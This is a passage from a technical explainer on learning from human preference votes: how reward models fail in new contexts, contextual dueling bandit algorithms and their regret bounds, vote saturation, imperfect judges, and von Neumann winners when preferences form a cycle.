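All the guarantees assume that the true utility belongs to the chosen class or is smooth enough for the network to approximate. If neither holds, a reward model can fail in new contexts even when the training data cover them well. Suppose people prefer a long answer to a short one with a margin of 1 when they want an essay, and with a margin of −1 when they want a yes or no. In the training data, 80% of prompts ask for essays. A utility with a single weight on length, fitted to these data, predicts that the long answer wins 64% of the time, whatever the prompt.

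If this reward model then serves users who ask for a yes or no 80% of the time, the long answer wins only 36% of their comparisons. Both kinds of prompt were common in training, so more votes of the same kind would only make the 64% estimate more precise. The developer needs a function in which the weight on length depends on the prompt.

A flexible enough function can still fail if the training contexts leave out a kind of user or task, as in the sky example with no expert votes. Its predictions for the missing contexts then depend on the developer's assumptions, such as the network's design or a penalty on large weights. A test on held-out novices would not reveal the problem.

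For a linear utility, a developer can calculate the coverage factor for each new pair and distrust predictions where it is high. This works only if the features capture how the new context differs from earlier ones. If they describe only the text and not the reader, coverage can look perfect even if no expert reader has ever voted.

Connectivity can indicate problems at the level of a whole dataset, but Pukdee and colleagues say it is still unclear how best to increase it in practice. Margins are even harder to check because they depend on the true utility, which the developer is trying to learn.

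The most direct check is to collect some votes from the contexts where the reward model will be used. Four hundred votes measure an accuracy near 80% to within about 4 percentage points. That is enough to detect a gap of 8 points, such as the one between the reward models trained on UltraFeedback and on HH-RLHF. Spreading these votes over 400 prompts is best, because a test on a few prompts could miss the ones where the reward model fails.

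## Choosing what to compare: contextual dueling bandits

A chat service that shows people two answers and asks which is better can choose which answers to compare. It learns faster by comparing answers it is unsure about, but real users then have to read them, and some will be bad. A **contextual dueling bandit** is the mathematical version of this problem. ("Bandit" comes from "one-armed bandit", an old name for a slot machine, because the original problem was to choose which machine to play.)

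### The problem and its regret

The learner is the algorithm that makes the choices. Each round $t$ has four steps:

1. A context $x_t$ arrives, along with the responses available in it.
2. The learner picks two responses, $a_t$ and $b_t$.
3. A judge votes for $a_t$ with probability $\sigma(r(x_t,a_t)-r(x_t,b_t))$ and otherwise for $b_t$.
4. The learner incurs regret, the utility lost because it didn't show the best response for $x_t$.

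The learner sees the vote but never the regret. In an ordinary contextual bandit, the learner picks one response and sees a numerical reward for it, such as the amount a customer spent. A vote gives information only about the difference between two responses, so the choice of the second matters as much as the choice of the first.

With a fixed dataset, somebody else has already chosen the pairs, and only the quality of the final system matters. *Provably Efficient RLHF Pipeline* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025) also describes a case between a fixed dataset and a deployed system, where a developer chooses prompts and pairs for paid annotators. A bad response carries no extra penalty in this case, so the developer can choose the pairs it is most uncertain about. Once the system has users, it has to weigh what it would learn from a comparison against the quality of the responses they would have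 to read.

Bengs, Saha and Hüllermeier (2022), in *Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits under Linear Stochastic Transitivity Models*, use two measures of regret. If $y^*_t$ is the best response in context $x_t$, the **average regret** of a round is

$$r(x_t,y^*_t)-\tfrac12\big[r(x_t,a_t)+r(x_t,b_t)\big],$$

and the **weak regret** is

$$r(x_t,y^*_t)-\max\big\{r(x_t,a_t),\,r(x_t,b_t)\big\}.$$

In the sky example, the expert's utilities are 0 for the plain answer and 2 for the technical one, so showing her both has an average regret of 1 and a weak regret of 0. Average regret suits a service whose users read both answers. It is zero only if both responses are as good as the best one, and a vote between two copies of the best response gives the learner no information. Weak regret suits users who keep the better answer and ignore the other. As long as the first response is the best, the learner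 can try any second response without adding weak regret. Weak regret is never larger than average regret, so an upper limit on average regret is also an upper limit on weak regret.

### How CoLSTIM chooses a pair

CoLSTIM, the algorithm that Bengs and colleagues propose, assumes a linear utility $r(x,y)=w\cdot\varphi(x,y)$ with known features and unknown weights. It starts with some random comparisons. In every later round, it finds the maximum likelihood estimate $\hat w$ from all the votes so far. It also keeps a matrix $M$, the sum of $z_s z_s^\top$ over past rounds, where $z_s$ is the feature difference of the pair compared in round $s$. For any list of features $z$, the width

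$$\|z\|=\sqrt{z^\top M^{-1}z}$$

measures how uncertain $\hat w\cdot z$ is. It falls as the learner compares more pairs that differ in the direction of $z$.

The first response, the leader $a$, is the one with the highest value of

$$\hat w\cdot\varphi(x,y)+\varepsilon_y\,\|\varphi(x,y)\|.$$

Here $\varepsilon_y$ is a random draw, clipped to a fixed range. For Bradley-Terry votes, the draw comes from a Gumbel distribution, so this step imitates a judge who picks the response with the highest noisy impression. The responses often have separate draws in early rounds, but they nearly always share one in later rounds.

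The second response, the challenger $b$, is the one with the highest value of

$$\hat w\cdot z_y+c\,\|z_y\|,\qquad z_y=\varphi(x,y)-\varphi(x,a),$$

where $c$ is a positive constant. This is an optimistic estimate of the response's margin over the leader. It favours responses that seem good and responses whose margin is uncertain. The leader itself scores zero, so if no other response could plausibly beat it, the learner compares the leader with itself.

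In one example round, each answer has two features. The first is 1 if the answer's level suits the reader and 0 otherwise, and the second is 1 if the answer has a diagram and 0 otherwise. So far the learner has compared 25 pairs that differed only in level, and the suitable answer won 18 of them. It has also compared 9 pairs that differed only in having a diagram, and the answer with the diagram won 6. The estimated weights are $\log(18/7)=0.94$ and $\log(6/3)=0.69$. The matrix $M$ has 25 and 9 on its diagonal, so the features' widths are $1/\sqrt{25}=0.20$ and $1/\sqrt 9=0.33$.

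Now an expert asks why the sky is blue, and three answers are available. Suppose all three share a draw of 0.5 in this round and $c=1$.

| Answer | Features | Estimated utility | Width | Score for leader | Score for challenger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | (1, 0) | 0.94 | 0.20 | 1.04 | 0 |
| Plain with diagram | (0, 1) | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| Plain | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.74 |

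The technical answer leads. The plain answer with a diagram becomes the challenger because it trails the leader by only an estimated 0.25, with a width of 0.39. The plain answer without a diagram is too far behind. Separate draws could have changed the leader. For example, draws of −0.6 for the technical answer and 0.9 for the plain answer with a diagram would have given them scores of 0.82 and 0.99.

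If the challenger wins the vote, the estimated weights become 0.85 and 0.94, and the answer with a diagram moves ahead. If the leader wins, they become 1.02 and 0.51. Either way, the width of the difference between the two answers falls from 0.39 to 0.36. If the true weights are 1 and 0.5, this round had an average regret of 0.25 and a weak regret of 0.

### Why no context needs to recur

The next reader may be a novice, for whom the plain answer is at the right level. The expert's vote still helps, because both readers have the same two weights. A short proof shows how this limits regret. Let the leader be the response with the highest estimated utility, which Bengs and colleagues' theorem allows as a limiting case. Suppose $c$ is large enough that $c\|z\|$ exceeds the error in every estimated margin, and let $z$ now be the feature difference between the two responses compared.

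The true margin of the best response $y^*$ over the leader is at most its optimistic margin. The challenger's optimistic margin is at least as high, since the learner chose the highest, and it exceeds the challenger's true margin by at most $2c\|z\|$. Therefore

$$r(x,y^*)-r(x,b)\le 2c\|z\|.$$

The challenger's estimated utility is no higher than the leader's, so $r(x,b)-r(x,a)\le c\|z\|$. Adding the two inequalities gives

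$$r(x,y^*)-r(x,a)\le 3c\|z\|.$$

The average regret in the round is therefore at most $2.5\,c\|z\|$. The learner has high regret only when it compares a pair with a large width, and that comparison shrinks the width.

The total is limited because there are only $d$ features to learn about. Each comparison multiplies the determinant of $M$ by $1+\|z\|^2$, and the determinant grows no faster than about $T^d$ over $T$ rounds. The squared widths therefore add up to at most about $2d\log T$. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the widths themselves add up to at most about $\sqrt{2dT\log T}$. The constant $c$ has to grow like $\sqrt{d\log T}$, which gives a total regret of order

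$$d\sqrt T\,\log T.$$

Like the bound for a fixed dataset, this bound doesn't include the number of distinct contexts. With 100 times as many rounds, total regret rises about tenfold, so regret per round falls to about a tenth.

Bengs and colleagues also prove lower bounds that apply to every algorithm. In the worst case, regret is at least of order $\sqrt{dT}$ if feature vectors have length at most 1, and of order $d\sqrt T$ if the only restriction is that each feature lies between −1 and 1. Both bounds hold even for weak regret, so letting the learner choose a poor second response without penalty doesn't improve the worst case.

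The upper bound assumes vectors of length at most 1, which leaves a gap of about $\sqrt d$, apart from logarithms. The gap closes if the widths shrink fast enough in every direction, which Bengs and colleagues say happens when the contexts are dense. This condition may be hard to meet, because a learner that has found good responses compares similar ones, which add little to $M$. A staged version of the algorithm achieves order $\sqrt{dT\log n}$ for $n$ responses, apart from logarithms of $T$, without the condition. The researchers left it out of their experiments because algorithms of this type tend to do badly in simulations.

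In simulations with 50 responses and 10 features, CoLSTIM had lower regret than the four alternatives tested. Two algorithms that ignore the context did about as badly as choosing pairs at random. CoLSTIM still did best when its noise distribution was wrong. However, the simulated utility was always linear, so the experiments don't test linearity, the assumption most likely to fail for free-form text.

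### When votes carry little information

Votes give little information about the size of a margin when one response is far better than the other, a problem known as **saturation**. The table shows how many votes it takes to estimate a margin with a standard error of 0.5.

| True margin | Chance that the better response wins | Slope of the logistic curve | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 16 |
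| 2 | 88.1% | 0.105 | 38 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | about 600 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | about 88,000 |

Older regret bounds contain a factor $\kappa$, one divided by the smallest possible slope, and $\kappa$ grows exponentially with the largest margin. Kayal, Vakili and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback*, calculate that $\kappa$ exceeds 22,028 if utilities lie between −5 and 5. Li and colleagues give an earlier algorithm's regret as order $d\kappa\sqrt T$, and CoLSTIM's constant $c$ grows with a similar factor.

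However, a learner needs to distinguish good responses from one another, and the margins between them are small. It shouldn't need to estimate exactly how bad a terrible response is. The exponential factor therefore depends on which pairs the learner compares.

Many methods compare a response from the current language model with one from the model they started with. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that this is a poor choice. If the starting model's response has utility 0, the current model's has 6, and the best possible response has 8, then the current and best responses beat the starting model's 99.75% and 99.97% of the time. Those two rates are very hard to tell apart. Compared directly, the best response beats the current one 88% of the time.

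Their algorithm, SE-POPO, therefore keeps replacing the opponent. In each stage, one response comes from a fixed opponent model and the other from the model in training, which learns to beat the opponent. The trained model then becomes the next opponent. If the best response is far better than the opponent's, it wins nearly every vote, so a model that wins almost as often must also be better than the opponent by at least some fixed amount. After about $R$ stages, where $R$ is the range of the utilities, the opponent is good enough for votes to be informative. The number of votes needed to come within $\epsilon$ of the best average utility is at most of order

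$$\frac{dR^7}{\epsilon^2},$$

apart from logarithms. This was the first such bound without an exponential factor. It is still large for moderate ranges, since $R^7$ is 10 million when $R=10$, while $e^{10}$ is about 22,000. Constants aside, $R^7$ is smaller than $e^R$ only when $R$ exceeds about 21.

The practical gains were small. Chen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds, with a reward model supplying the votes. Its length-corrected score on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark was 40.1%, compared with 38.2% for an earlier exploration method and 36.1% for training without deliberate exploration. On new prompts like those in training, the win rates were 73.3%, 73.0% and 72.4%, respectively.

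They also tested the choice of opponent separately. After three rounds, a model trained on pairs of its own responses beat the starting model 91.2% of the time, compared with 89.4% for a model trained against the starting model's responses. According to the paper, the second model's rewards hardly improved in the last round. The second model has the higher average reward in the paper's table, but the two entries appear to be swapped, since the first model has that reward elsewhere in the paper.

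SE-POPO's guarantee concerns the final model. For the utility lost during learning, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation*, propose an algorithm called SI-CDB. Its leader $a$ is the response with the highest estimated utility. It then considers every utility function that fits the past votes nearly as well as the best-fitting one, $\hat r$. From these it picks a function $r$ and a challenger $b$ together, to maximise

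$$2r(x,b)-\hat r(x,b)-2r(x,a).$$

This favours a challenger with a high estimated utility whose margin over the leader could plausibly be much larger than estimated.

The proof relies on counting the regret of both responses. If both are close to the best, the margin between them is small, which puts the vote on the steep part of the logistic curve, where it is most informative. If only the leader's regret counted, the learner could compare an excellent response with a terrible one, incur no penalty for the terrible one, and learn almost nothing. So even a developer who cares only about the leader benefits from an algorithm that limits the regret of both.

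For a linear utility with values between $-B$ and $B$, SI-CDB's regret is at most of order

$$d\sqrt{BT}+\frac{d^2B^2}{\sigma'(2B)^2},$$

apart from logarithms, where $\sigma'$ is the slope of the logistic curve. The exponential factor appears only in the second term, which hardly grows with $T$. That term can still dominate for a very long time. Ignoring constants, the first term overtakes it after about $8{,}000\,d^2$ rounds if $B=1$, but only after about $3\times10^{19}\,d^2$ rounds if $B=5$. No service will run that long, so for large margins the result is mainly of theoretical interest unless the bound is loose. SI-CDB also has to search over all plausible utility functions in every round, which is slow.

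Kayal and colleagues remove $\kappa$ from the leading term for a different class of utilities. They study a single fixed context and assume only that similar responses have similar utilities, as measured by a chosen similarity function. Their algorithm repeatedly compares the most uncertain pairs and drops responses that are unlikely to be the best. The remaining responses become more evenly matched, so votes stay informative. The number of votes needed to find a nearly optimal response is of the same order as the number of numerical scores needed. This is surprising because a vote carries only one bit, though the two numbers may still differ by a large constant factor.

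A learner can also include information gain directly in its objective. The algorithm in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Information-Directed Sampling* (Qi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) maximises expected utility plus a multiple of expected information gain. A saturated comparison adds little to the information term. The guarantee covers regret averaged over a prior distribution of environments, not worst-case regret.

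### Computation and imperfect judges

An algorithm that refits its utility to all past votes in every round gets slower as votes accumulate. Over $T$ rounds, the total time grows like $T^2\log T$, and the learner has to store every vote. Li and colleagues instead use each vote to update the weights once, then discard the vote. The update keeps a running matrix like $M$ but weights each comparison by the slope of the logistic curve, so comparisons with a nearly certain predicted outcome count for less. Time per round and storage no longer grow with the number of votes. The regret bound also improves from order $d\kappa\sqrt T$ to $d\sqrt{\kappa T}$, which is about 150 times smaller if $\kappa$ is 22,000.

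They tested the update by training reward models on 6,400 UltraFeedback comparisons, which the algorithm chose either for their uncertainty or at random.

| Choice of pairs | Update | Accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Refit | 69.5% | 4,876 seconds |
| Most uncertain | Refit | 69.8% | 4,982 seconds |
| Random | One pass | 69.0% | 1,456 seconds |
| Most uncertain | One pass | 70.4% | 1,489 seconds |

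The one-pass update was more than three times as fast. Choosing uncertain pairs improved results by 1.5 percentage points with the one-pass update but only 0.3 with refitting, which is less than the variation between runs. The saving in computation is therefore better established than the saving in votes.

All these guarantees assume that the votes follow a single utility function. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, allow $M$ judges to vote in each of $K$ rounds and to deviate from an ideal judge. For each judge, the differences between that judge's preference probabilities and the ideal ones sum to at most $\omega$ over all rounds. Their algorithm's regret is of order $\sqrt{K/M}+\omega$ up to logarithmic factors, and they prove that no algorithm can improve on this by more than such factors. With 10,000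 rounds and four judges, the first term is 50. If each judge is off by 5 percentage points in every round, $\omega$ is 500, so adding judges would reduce the regret only slightly.

Treating the votes as unbiased can be much worse, with a regret of order $\omega\sqrt K$ or $K$, whichever is smaller. Lasting differences between judges, such as those between novices and experts, make $\omega$ grow in proportion to $K$ unless the context records them. Even the best guarantee then can't rule out regret proportional to $K$.

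### Staying near a reference model

Regret can grow far more slowly than $\sqrt T$ if the learner and the best model are both scored with the usual penalty for moving away from a reference model. Without the penalty, the best choice is the response with the highest utility, and a small error $e$ in the estimates can make the learner switch to a response that is worse by about $e$. With the penalty, the best choice is a probability distribution over responses. The same error shifts the probabilities slightly, and the loss is about $e^2$ because the objective is smooth and curved at its peak.

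Suppose the error in round $t$ is $1/\sqrt t$. Over a million rounds, the errors add up to about 2,000, but their squares add up to only about 14. Over $T$ rounds, the first sum grows like $\sqrt T$ and the second like $\log T$.

The penalty can also make deliberate exploration unnecessary. With the usual Kullback-Leibler penalty, the best model still gives some probability to every response the reference model might write, so sampling from it still produces alternatives. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves that a learner can efficiently sample from the model that looks best so far, without an exploration bonus, under both Bradley-Terry and more general preferences.

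Earlier proofs that regret grows slowly used the exact formula for the best model under the Kullback-Leibler penalty. Lee and colleagues show that any strongly convex penalty is enough, meaning one that curves upwards at least as fast as some quadratic. Their setting also allows cyclic preferences. If the available responses cover every direction of the feature space, greedy sampling with $d$ features has a regret after $T$ rounds of order $d^4(\log T)^2$ or $d^2\sqrt T$, whichever is smaller. With 10 features and all other constants set to 1, the logarithmic bound becomes the smaller one only after about 2 billion rounds. This bound also grows as the penalty weakens. Low regret under this measure doesn't mean that users get the best responses, because a strong penalty keeps even the ideal model close to the reference model, which may be mediocre.

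### When no utility exists

If preferences within a context form a cycle, there may be no best response for the learner to find. Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015), in *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, replace it with a **von Neumann winner**, which is the Nash equilibrium described earlier: a random choice that beats or ties every response on average. Let $p(y,y')$ be the probability that $y$ beats $y'$, with a response counted as beating itself half the time. The probabilities $q(y)$ of choosing each response must satisfy

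$$\sum_y q(y)\,p(y,y')\ge\tfrac12\quad\text{for every response } y'.$$

Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time, and C beats A 80% of the time. The von Neumann winner picks A a third of the time, B half the time and C a sixth of the time. Against A, it wins $\tfrac13(0.5)+\tfrac12(0.4)+\tfrac16(0.8)=50\%$ of votes, and it also wins half against B and against C. Any single response loses to one of the others at least 60% of the time.

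A von Neumann winner always exists. To see why, imagine a game in which two players each pick a response and the vote decides who wins. This is a symmetric zero-sum game, so John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees a randomized strategy that does at least as well as any opponent. Adding copies of one response to the list doesn't change how a von Neumann winner performs against the other responses, but it can change which response is the Borda winner.

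When there are contexts, Dudík and colleagues randomise over policies, rules that assign a response to each context. The mixture beats or ties every policy in a chosen class on average over contexts. It does the same within each context only if the class is rich enough. Suppose half of the readers in the original sky example are novices, and the class has only two policies, "always plain" and "always technical". "Always technical" wins 57.5% of votes overall, so it is the von Neumann winner, even though novices prefer the plain answer 73% of the time. If the class includes a policy that adapts to the reader, that policy wins instead.

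Their first algorithm runs two copies of an ordinary contextual bandit algorithm against each other. Each copy picks one of the two responses and receives 1 if its response wins and −1 if it loses. With $K$ responses and a class of $N$ policies, regret is of order $\sqrt{KT\log N}$, even if an adversary picks the contexts. Regret here measures how much more often the best policy would have beaten the chosen responses than lost to them, rather than the utility given up. Having a billion policies adds little to the number of votes needed, since $\log(10^9)$ is about 21, but the algorithm has to store and update a billion weights.

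Two other algorithms avoid this by using a standard classification method to search the policies. They first compare random pairs, then compute an approximate von Neumann winner and use it from then on. Their regret grows like $T^{2/3}$ instead of $\sqrt T$. Over a million rounds, that is 10,000 instead of 1,000, ignoring other factors.

The generalised bilinear preference model that Lee and colleagues use gives cycles more structure. It is close to the general preference model, but it starts from known features of each response. The log-odds that $y$ beats $y'$ are

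$$\varphi(x,y)^\top\,\Theta\;\varphi(x,y'),$$

where $\Theta$ is an unknown matrix that changes sign when its rows and columns swap. A linear utility is a special case if one of the features is a constant. The learner can predict votes on new responses from their features, which Dudík and colleagues' method can't do unless the policies themselves use such features. But $\Theta$ has $d(d-1)/2$ free entries. With the 4,096 features of a typical language model, that is about 8.4 million numbers, against 4,096 weights for a linear utility. Lee and colleagues reduce the number by assuming that $\Theta$ has low rank.

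An algorithm that assumes a utility may, when preferences form a cycle, settle on a response that people would usually reject in favour of another. Searching for the von Neumann winner avoids that assumption. If a utility does exist, the von Neumann winner is the response with the highest utility, so the more general method finds the same answer. It usually needs more votes, though, because it can't infer how A compares with C from votes on A against B and B against C.

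The target also changes when several kinds of people vote and the data doesn't record who they are. A von Neumann winner depends only on how often each response wins. In the earlier example of a 70% majority and a minority with much stronger preferences, it always picks the majority's favourite, which has the lower average utility.
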